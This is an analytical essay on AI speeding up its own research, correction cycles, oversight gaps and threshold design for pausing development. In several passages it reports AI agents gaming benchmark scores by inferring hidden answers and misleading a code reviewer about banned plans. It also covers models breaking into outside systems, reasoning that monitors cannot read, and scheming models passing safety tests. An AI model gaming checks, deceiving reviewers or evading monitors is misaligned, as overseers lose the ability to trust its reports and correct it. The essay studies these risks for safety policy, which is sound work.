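AI that speeds up capabilities research can also speed up alignment research. If it sped up both equally, the argument from lost time would fail. In their September paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues accept that AI could accelerate safety research and count this among the reasons the harm might be less than they fear.

A little arithmetic shows how much of the correction cycle AI would have to speed up. When progress runs at s times the baseline pace, the window shrinks to 1/s of its original length, so the cycle must shrink to 1/s as well. Even if AI made part of the cycle instantaneous, the rest would take as long as before. AI must therefore be able to speed up at least this share of the cycle:

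1 − 1/s

To keep pace, the cycle of finding and correcting misalignment must shorten by half if AI research doubles in speed and by four fifths if it speeds up fivefold. The 2026 incidents suggest that the cycle takes an estimated 6 to 9.5 months, and changes to training take 17% to 32% of that time. Instant retraining would therefore not be enough to keep pace with a doubling, and neither would instant diagnosis and retraining together, which would save 33% to 47%. Adding instant detection would save 67% to 79%, which is enough for a doubling but not for a fivefold speed-up. The main experiments on automated alignment research test only the search for better training methods.

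### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents can find training methods that correct known kinds of misbehaviour. The study, done largely at Anthropic, covered ten failures in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
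|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by an adversarial prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
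| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five automated researchers, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a researcher read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the researcher trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The rules banned using benchmark data or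 copying behaviour from Claude or another stronger model, so that improvements had to come from the method.

The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result each method covered:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The study measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the shares of the gaps closed using a geometric mean. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. If a model doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, its combined score is zero. This rewards researchers for fixing the behaviour in general. The study also rejected methods that clearly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

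According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced almost all the failures in audits by Petri, a tool that stages adversarial conversations. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Someone therefore has to build several good tests of a failure before this kind of automation can help correct it.

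### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and the study's team then implemented it and trained the target model three times. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

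Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have more time and resources to develop stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

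Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while ideas from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. One researcher therefore came much closer to the agents than the averages suggest, without any chance to test the idea.

The agents did not seem to need human ideas for this work. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar performance.

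In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising its results on the Petri audits, which had served as an independent check in the main experiment, and Anthropic's own training also had to deal with problems outside the ten failures.

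A search that takes two or three days could shorten a correction cycle by weeks. But nobody tested whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers train models to work as agents. The ten failures also leave out others that matter in deployed models, such as political bias. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported in March that an automated agent could reduce political bias with little human help, so the approach probably extends to more failures that researchers can measure.

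### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had applied automated research to a problem more central to controlling very capable AI. They asked how a strong model can learn from the flawed supervision of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI that surpasses them. The study measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

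PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student performs after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task in which models judge which of two chat responses is better. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code. They did better when each had a different, deliberately vague starting point, because agents that all started alike soon converged on similar ideas.

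This comparison also favours the agents. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test. They could also invent methods, while the two people tuned known ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

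Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simple implementation explains the small gain, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The August study made some progress on this problem. In an additional experiment, its agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, though each run took a week.

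The April agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the resulting scores to work out the hidden answers. The team caught and disqualified these entries. An automated researcher can try many such tricks in a day, and people have to inspect the results until someone anticipates the tricks.

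### Research without a score

Neither study required the agents to decide what would count as a solution. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left that decision to the agents. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper, by a team including researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables.

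The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They fixed faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the original authors. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

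AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The reviewers' performance gives some hope that AI could help judge research before it can do good research. But the reviewers saw only bad papers from these agents, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

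Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. A rerun of the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses, but the team has not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The standard was also much higher than in the August study, because the agents had to match months of human work instead of ideas that took up to eight hours. Even so, the same model outperformed experienced researchers when a program scored every attempt but failed badly when it had to judge the value of its own findings.

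Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI development may depend more on improving well-defined scores than on open-ended research. If so, agents with poor judgement could speed up capabilities research considerably, while people would still have to do the parts of alignment research that need judgement. That would make their result less reassuring about runaway acceleration than it first appears, and would weaken the hope that alignment research will keep up.

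### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A higher score on a coding test is usually good evidence that a model codes better, but a lower rate of observed deception could mean that a model is more honest or just better at hiding its lies.

Measurement can also take longer, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The August agents could try many methods because each needed only about 30 minutes of training. At that rate, five agents working in parallel could finish the training for 150 attempts in 15 hours, but they would need 90 days if each attempt took three days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments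 will work, so that researchers can skip the least promising ones.

Faster research also needs more checking. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it receives. By oversight they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The gap can grow even while oversight improves. Suppose people check all 100 of the important research decisions a company makes each week. If AI triples the number of decisions and better tools let the same people check twice as many, they will check 200 out of 300 and leave 100 unchecked.

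AI would need less oversight if it made fewer mistakes than people do. Faster progress would increase the need for oversight, because a decision to build the next model could lead to a much larger jump in capability than it would today. A company can also fail to use the oversight it has, as OpenAI did when it didn't run its monitors on the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

Chan and colleagues propose measurements that would test the objection. Companies could use surveys or randomised trials to compare how much AI helps safety staff and capabilities staff. They could also re-examine earlier work to count the errors reviewers had missed. If safety teams gained as much speed as capabilities teams and reviewers missed no more errors than before, the case for a threshold based on lost time would be much weaker.

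### Judging whether a model is trustworthy

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Raising a model's honesty score is a crisp task because researchers can check whether they have succeeded. Deciding whether the model is safe enough to use is a fuzzy task because experts may disagree about what the evidence means, and they can't settle the matter by giving a potentially dangerous model a chance to do serious harm. They have to infer how it would behave from tests that only approximate the real situation.

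Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automation could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is sabotaging the research. One reason is that different pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. It then passes ten tests, each of which an honest model would always pass and a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000. If they all share the same weakness, so that a scheming model passes either all of them or none, it falls only to about 1 in 19. A large volume of automated research could create false confidence in the same way, especially when every researcher is a copy of the same model.

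Errors in research done by AI models may also be harder to find. Developers train models to produce work that human graders approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a wrong conclusion, but a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers that its safety assessment was wrong.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows the difference between fixing a known failure and finding an unknown one. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed when they broke into outside systems. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Automated researchers can now try to improve a model's score on these tests, which they could not do before someone knew what to test for. Davidson's rule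 that alignment should get more than twice as much inference compute as capabilities would allow many more scored experiments, but it would help less with finding unknown failures.

There are two main ideas for getting AI to do fuzzy work reliably. Developers could train it on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods will help train agents for work that is hard to verify. If they do, the April study's work on such methods will have mattered more than the time the study saved. Bowkis and colleagues consider both ideas unproven for alignment research. People can't easily confirm that a skill has carried over to tasks they can't grade, and some of the smaller judgements may be as contentious as the original one.

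### Researchers that may be misaligned

A company that relies on AI to correct misalignment has to trust that AI. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next is safe. A scheming model or an honest mistake early in this chain could undermine everything after it. If each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. With a new model every six weeks, a company would reach its tenth assessment in about 14 months.

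The August study guarded against untrustworthy agents by hiding the final test data from them and having monitoring models read their code. A later search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure. However, the reviewer and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

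Using an older model that people have studied for longer could reduce the danger, but that model would have to correct a more capable successor. The Sonnet 5 experiment is limited evidence that this is possible, because Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index. If capabilities rise by 15 points a year, a model that people have studied for six months is 7.5 points behind the newest one. At 30 points a year, it is 15 points behind and may be unable to understand or correct its successor. Faster progress would force developers to choose between a less capable model and one they have had less time to study.

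Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its search had caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tended to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning. It warned that this might not hold for future models. OpenAI has already reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

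OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed its thinking inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. A long alignment project would need a great deal of reasoning, so monitors might still catch sabotage there. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and let the model do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried more about competitors than about Astra itself, because competitors might take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

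If developers couldn't read an AI's reasoning, they would have to check its alignment research in slower ways, such as repeating experiments independently or studying the AI's internal workings. That could use up much of the time automation had saved.

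## Where to set the threshold if time is the danger

A company that wants its threshold to protect the time for correcting misalignment has to start responding while enough of that time is left. It needs to put safeguards in place and complete at least one correction cycle. Let C be the length of the cycle in months, L the months needed to prepare safeguards and s the speed-up factor. Let D be the distance left when the company starts to respond, in months of baseline progress. One correction fits if

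D ≥ s × (C + L)

Like the earlier formulas, this example is an illustration and isn't taken from any company. The 2026 incidents suggest that a cycle takes at least six months. If safeguards take another three, the company needs at least nine months. At double the baseline pace, it must respond while at least 18 months of baseline progress remain. In the 24-month example, that means responding before it has used more than six months of that progress. At five times the baseline pace, it would need at least 45 months of baseline progress, nearly twice the 24 available, so no trigger would be early enough unless the company also slowed down.

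Preparation time depends on the danger. Chan and colleagues think defences against hacking could keep pace with attacks, because both are largely digital, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A company that can prepare safeguards and correct the model at the same time needs only as much time as the longer task takes.

Because the formula depends only on the pace, the threshold should count speed-ups from any cause, unlike Davidson's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. A company can investigate the cause after it starts to respond.

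If too little time is left, the response has to add some. The shortest halt that makes room for one correction is

halt = C + L − D/s

If 12 months of progress at the baseline rate remain and research moves at twice that rate, the company has six calendar months. It needs nine, so it must stop capabilities work for three months. Better security or more frequent reports would not provide that extra time.

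### Progress used up before each alarm

If a company waits until it has measured a speed-up, AI keeps advancing in the meantime, which leaves less time to correct misalignment. The table shows how much baseline progress happens between the start of the speed-up and the point when the company can confirm it. The fourth column gives the figures for a pace that jumps overnight to five times the baseline.

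| Trigger | Lowest speed that qualifies | Baseline progress used at that speed | Baseline progress used after a fivefold jump | Response that gains time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, standard warning | Three years of progress in 18 months | 36 months | 22.5 months | Pause |
| Davidson, quick version | One year in six months | 12 months | 7.5 months | Pause |
| Anthropic, if it observes a full year | Two years in one | 24 months | 15 months | None in its policy |
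| OpenAI, if "several months" means six | Fivefold for six months | 30 months | 30 months | Halt |
| OpenAI, if it means three | Fivefold for three months | 15 months | 15 months | Halt |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Undefined | Unknown | Unknown | Delay before the model may automate research |

Suppose the speed-up begins just as misalignment becomes noticeable, with 24 months of baseline progress left before the window for correcting it closes. At the lowest qualifying speeds, Davidson's standard warning and the six-month version of OpenAI's would come after the window had closed, and Anthropic's would come as it closed. Only Davidson's quick version would leave as much as six calendar months.

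Davidson's figures cover only software progress. If software accounts for half of all progress, as he guesses, the standard warning would use up 27 months of overall progress and the quick version would use up nine months.

A lower multiple does not guarantee an earlier alarm, because the timing also depends on how long the company must observe the speed-up. After a fivefold jump, Davidson's standard test for a doubling takes 4.5 months to trigger. A fivefold test that needs only three months of data triggers sooner, after a third less progress.

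Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be equivalent in the amount of extra progress they represent, assuming both companies use the same baseline. Doubling the pace for a year produces 12 months of progress beyond what the company would otherwise have made. So does a fivefold pace for three months, since each month adds four extra months of progress. But the two thresholds can still give very different amounts of warning. If the pace doubles and stays there, Anthropic's threshold triggers after a year and OpenAI's never does.

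### Projections

A company can avoid some of this delay by acting on a forecast, as Anthropic did in November when it based its determination partly on future models. With a perfect forecast, it could respond before the speed-up began, without using up any of the distance.

Real forecasts are much less reliable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best-informed outside study of one company's pace. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence that Anthropic would face major limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of those limits changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

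Waiting for certainty also loses time. If Anthropic's models had already crossed its threshold by 15 July, as METR considered plausible, the company announced it 118 days later. At double the old pace, those 118 days would have brought as much progress as nearly eight months did before.

A company can match its response to the strength of the evidence. A credible forecast could be enough for it to start building safeguards and bring in outside evaluators, which would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong. A measured speed-up could then trigger the more expensive step of holding back capabilities work.

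### Automation as an early sign

The level of automation can also serve as a warning, because a company can see how much work it hands to AI before the resulting models exist. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking.

AI passes Threshold One when it automates most of a developer's internal research and engineering. The test is whether taking AI agents away from software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff would halve output, AI passes this threshold when it roughly doubles the staff's output.

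Research labour would probably double long before the pace of progress did. By Cotra's rough conversion, doubling research labour would raise the pace only about 1.2 times, so work that would otherwise take 24 months would still take more than 19. Anthropic's staff have reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. Even if they overstated the gain fourfold, the company would be past Threshold One.

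AI passes Threshold Two when it can quickly improve itself or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. It must also need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They acknowledge that AI may never reach this threshold if software can't improve that quickly with that much computing power. The threshold would be a poor warning that time to correct misalignment is running out, because by then a model could be very close to the point where people can no longer correct it safely.

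Clymer and colleagues intend both thresholds as deadlines, and call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". By Threshold One, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and be able to detect agents misusing computing power. By Threshold Two, they should be telling their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and should have security strong enough to stop thieves and the AI itself from taking the software.

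The reason for setting deadlines is that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, by the paper's estimate. At double the baseline pace, two years of preparation would use up 48 months of baseline progress, twice as much as in the example. No speed threshold could start that work early enough. A developer that began when the paper came out in 2025 would finish in 2027 at the earliest, after Anthropic had announced its doubling. Slow preparations therefore have to start while progress is still at the baseline pace, and only safeguards that take weeks or a few months can wait until after the alarm.

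### A two-month time horizon

A critic of OpenAI's fivefold threshold has suggested that the company halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes the time horizon as the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

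The critic chose two months because a good researcher might need that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether a model had reached it, and the critic wanted an independent body to do so. A horizon also gives early warning, because evaluators can test a new model before it has spent months speeding up research.

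Nobody can currently measure a horizon that long. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. To test for a horizon of that length, METR would need tasks that take people months, and would have to measure how long people take to do them.

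When models will reach the line is just as uncertain. Going from 16 hours to 350 takes about 4.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues say the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, models would reach the line about 13 months after Mythos Preview, in mid-2027. At the seven-month doubling time used by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, it would take 31 months.

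A fixed capability threshold also leaves less time to correct misalignment when progress is faster. If, at the baseline pace, AI reached a two-month horizon 18 months before safe correction stopped being possible, the company would have nine months at double that pace and 3.6 months at five times that pace. To keep the same amount of time, it would have to move the threshold to a shorter horizon whenever progress sped up.

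### A test for a break in the trend

An outside auditor could apply the trend-break test that Anterola and colleagues propose to every company. The auditor would take the baseline rate from the company's own past scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index and calculate the speed-up as

(gain in score ÷ time between models) ÷ baseline rate

A company crosses the threshold if this comes to at least five and the models are at least three months apart. If it releases models more often, the auditor compares the newest with an older one.

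Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, well short of fivefold.

A test set at two would have triggered in April 2026, seven months before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Anthropic believed that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview, so under a rule that requires AI to have caused the acceleration, this would have been a false alarm. But the company had made almost 12 months of baseline progress in less than four and a half months, and had that much less time to correct misalignment.

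The baseline should be the pace of research in a fixed period. If the pace rose by 50% every year and a company always compared it with the previous year's, the company would report a 1.5-fold speed-up each time. After three years, its research would be moving 3.4 times as fast as at the start, but it would never have reported a doubling.

Anterola and colleagues chose five because it fits the wording of all three companies' thresholds, so each should be willing to accept it as a minimum. They did not derive it from how long it takes to correct misalignment. They also warn that the test measures gains the company made before it had the new model to help with research, so the company may already be moving faster when the auditor reports. Because the auditor may have to rely on public release dates, a company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. Auditors with access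 to internal models could prevent this.

Their method would fit the argument from lost time better if it used a lower multiple. Confirming a doubling over three months uses up six months of baseline progress. In the 24-month example, that leaves 18 months of baseline progress, which would take nine calendar months at the doubled pace. This is exactly enough time for three months of preparation and a six-month correction cycle.

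If a cycle takes 9.5 months, the longer estimate, the company would need 12.5 months and would have to halt for 3.5 months. A threshold of 1.5 would avoid the halt, because three months at that pace leaves 19.5 months of baseline progress, which would take 13 calendar months at the same pace. On these assumptions, the threshold should be between 1.5 and 2, and measurement should take no more than three months.

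These numbers depend on the assumed distance of 24 months. If the real distance is 12 months, a doubling confirmed after three months leaves only three more. If a company published its estimates of the distance, the correction cycle and the preparation time, outsiders could at least challenge its choice of threshold.

### Limiting the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found the word vague and proposed a more precise meaning. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers and building applications, making AI safer, or helping society withstand AI's effects.

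Safety research could shorten the correction cycle. Serving customers would only slow capabilities research, by taking computing power away from it. That slowdown might not last, because customers' payments would help the company buy more chips. IFP also says paced research could still advance much faster than research does today. If correction takes as long as it does now, an agreed pace of four times the baseline would leave only six months in the 24-month example.

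Limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, which Chan and colleagues want governments to consider, would control the speed-up factor directly. To leave room for one correction, the highest safe pace is

s = D/(C + L)

If preparation and correction take nine months, a company could run at 2.7 times the baseline pace when 24 months of progress remained and at twice the baseline when 18 remained. At nine months it would have to return to the baseline pace, and then slow further. If it always ran at the limit, the remaining progress would halve about every six months without reaching zero. The company would eventually almost stop, unless its researchers found faster ways to correct models or learned to correct more capable ones.

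A limit like this would be hard to set up in the middle of an acceleration. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare their powers in advance and use them as evidence emerges, because progress could move faster than ordinary policymaking. For example, they suggest working out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. If a government took a year after a doubling to pass the necessary law, the delay would use up the whole 24-month distance.

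### False alarms and delayed benefits

A company that acts earlier will more often act on a mistaken estimate. METR put Anthropic's speed-up at about two, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. If the true figure were 1.1, Anthropic would have little reason to change anything.

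Measuring over short periods makes this worse. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year on a capability index, and each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. Over three months it should gain 3.75 points, but about 9% of the time random error would push the measured gain to at least 7.5 points, making the pace appear to have doubled. The chance of a false doubling falls to 0.4% over six months and is negligible over a year. A three-month test for a fivefold speed-up would also almost never give a false alarm, which is an advantage of OpenAI's high multiple.

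With a test every quarter, the three-month version would raise a false alarm about once every 11 quarters. The company would lose about 8% of its working time if it halted for three months after each one, or between 1% and 2% if it halted for two weeks while it repeated the measurement. The test would miss a real doubling half the time on the first attempt, so it makes sense to investigate at a lower reading, such as 1.5.

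Halts also delay benefits. IFP mentions economic growth and cures for diseases, and Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring some benefits forward by years or decades. A halt harms people whom an earlier cure would have helped, whether or not it prevents a disaster. IFP therefore prefers policies that would do little harm, or be useful in other ways, if the risk turns out to be small, and that do not slow the spread of existing AI.

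But a halt during a speed-up doesn't necessarily make overall progress slower than it was before the speed-up. At double the baseline pace, a company makes 24 months of baseline progress in 12 months. With a nine-month halt, the same progress takes 21 months, still three months less than at the old pace. Society would lose part of the acceleration, but the benefits would arrive no later than people could have expected before the speed-up.

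### Rivals that do not slow down

A company that halts alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it.

This is a serious objection to long halts, but it is also a reason to act early. If preparation and correction take nine months, a company that confirms a doubling after three months needs no halt, as long as its pace doesn't rise further. If it takes six months to confirm the doubling, it needs a three-month halt, and if it takes a year, it needs to halt for the full nine months. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company might manage a three-month halt without losing its lead, but probably not a nine-month one.

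A shared threshold would reduce the disadvantage further. Anterola and colleagues argue that a common minimum relieves the pressure on companies to match the one with the weakest rule. Between countries, this works only if each side can check the other. IFP recommends developing technology to verify how data centres use their chips, and tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment so that the United States has a longer lead and can use the extra time for safety. But export controls could also make China less willing to agree to a common limit.

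Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favours. A published formula applied by independent auditors would be harder to abuse this way than an official's power to decide case by case.

### A line at human control

Dean Ball would draw the line elsewhere. In Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes between weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, and strong recursion, in which the technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Weak recursion is common in history. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. As far as Ball knows, strong recursion has never happened.

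He wants laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". He sees almost no evidence that any company is close to giving up that control. For weak recursion, he supports outside evaluators inside the largest companies, public reports of worrying incidents, strong security and audits, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would hold back medicine and materials science as well as safety research.

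Ball is right that speed is harmless as long as correction keeps up. His objection to a ban is also strong, but a speed threshold doesn't require a ban. A company can limit its pace while its staff continue to use AI for every kind of research.

Ball's own standard may also require more time than he allows for. Suppose managers approve every training run, but each new model arrives before researchers have found out what was wrong with the last one. The managers could refuse, but it is doubtful that they are really in control, because they are approving models that nobody has had time to understand. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI considerably more dangerous over the next year or so, and most of his safeguards would reveal a problem without giving anyone more time to fix it.

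The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is working on a similar distinction. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configuration clearly affects the risk, since an agent that suggests code for a person to review is easier to stop than one that can choose training data and start training runs without approval. A company could require a safety review before giving agents those permissions, however fast it was progressing. False alarms would do little harm, because the review would delay only that one use of AI.

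Rules of this kind protect against sabotage and loss of oversight better than a speed threshold does. They protect less well against lost time, because routine use of AI by many people can add up to a large acceleration. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while human researchers still directed most of the work, so a rule that covered only autonomous research might never have taken effect.
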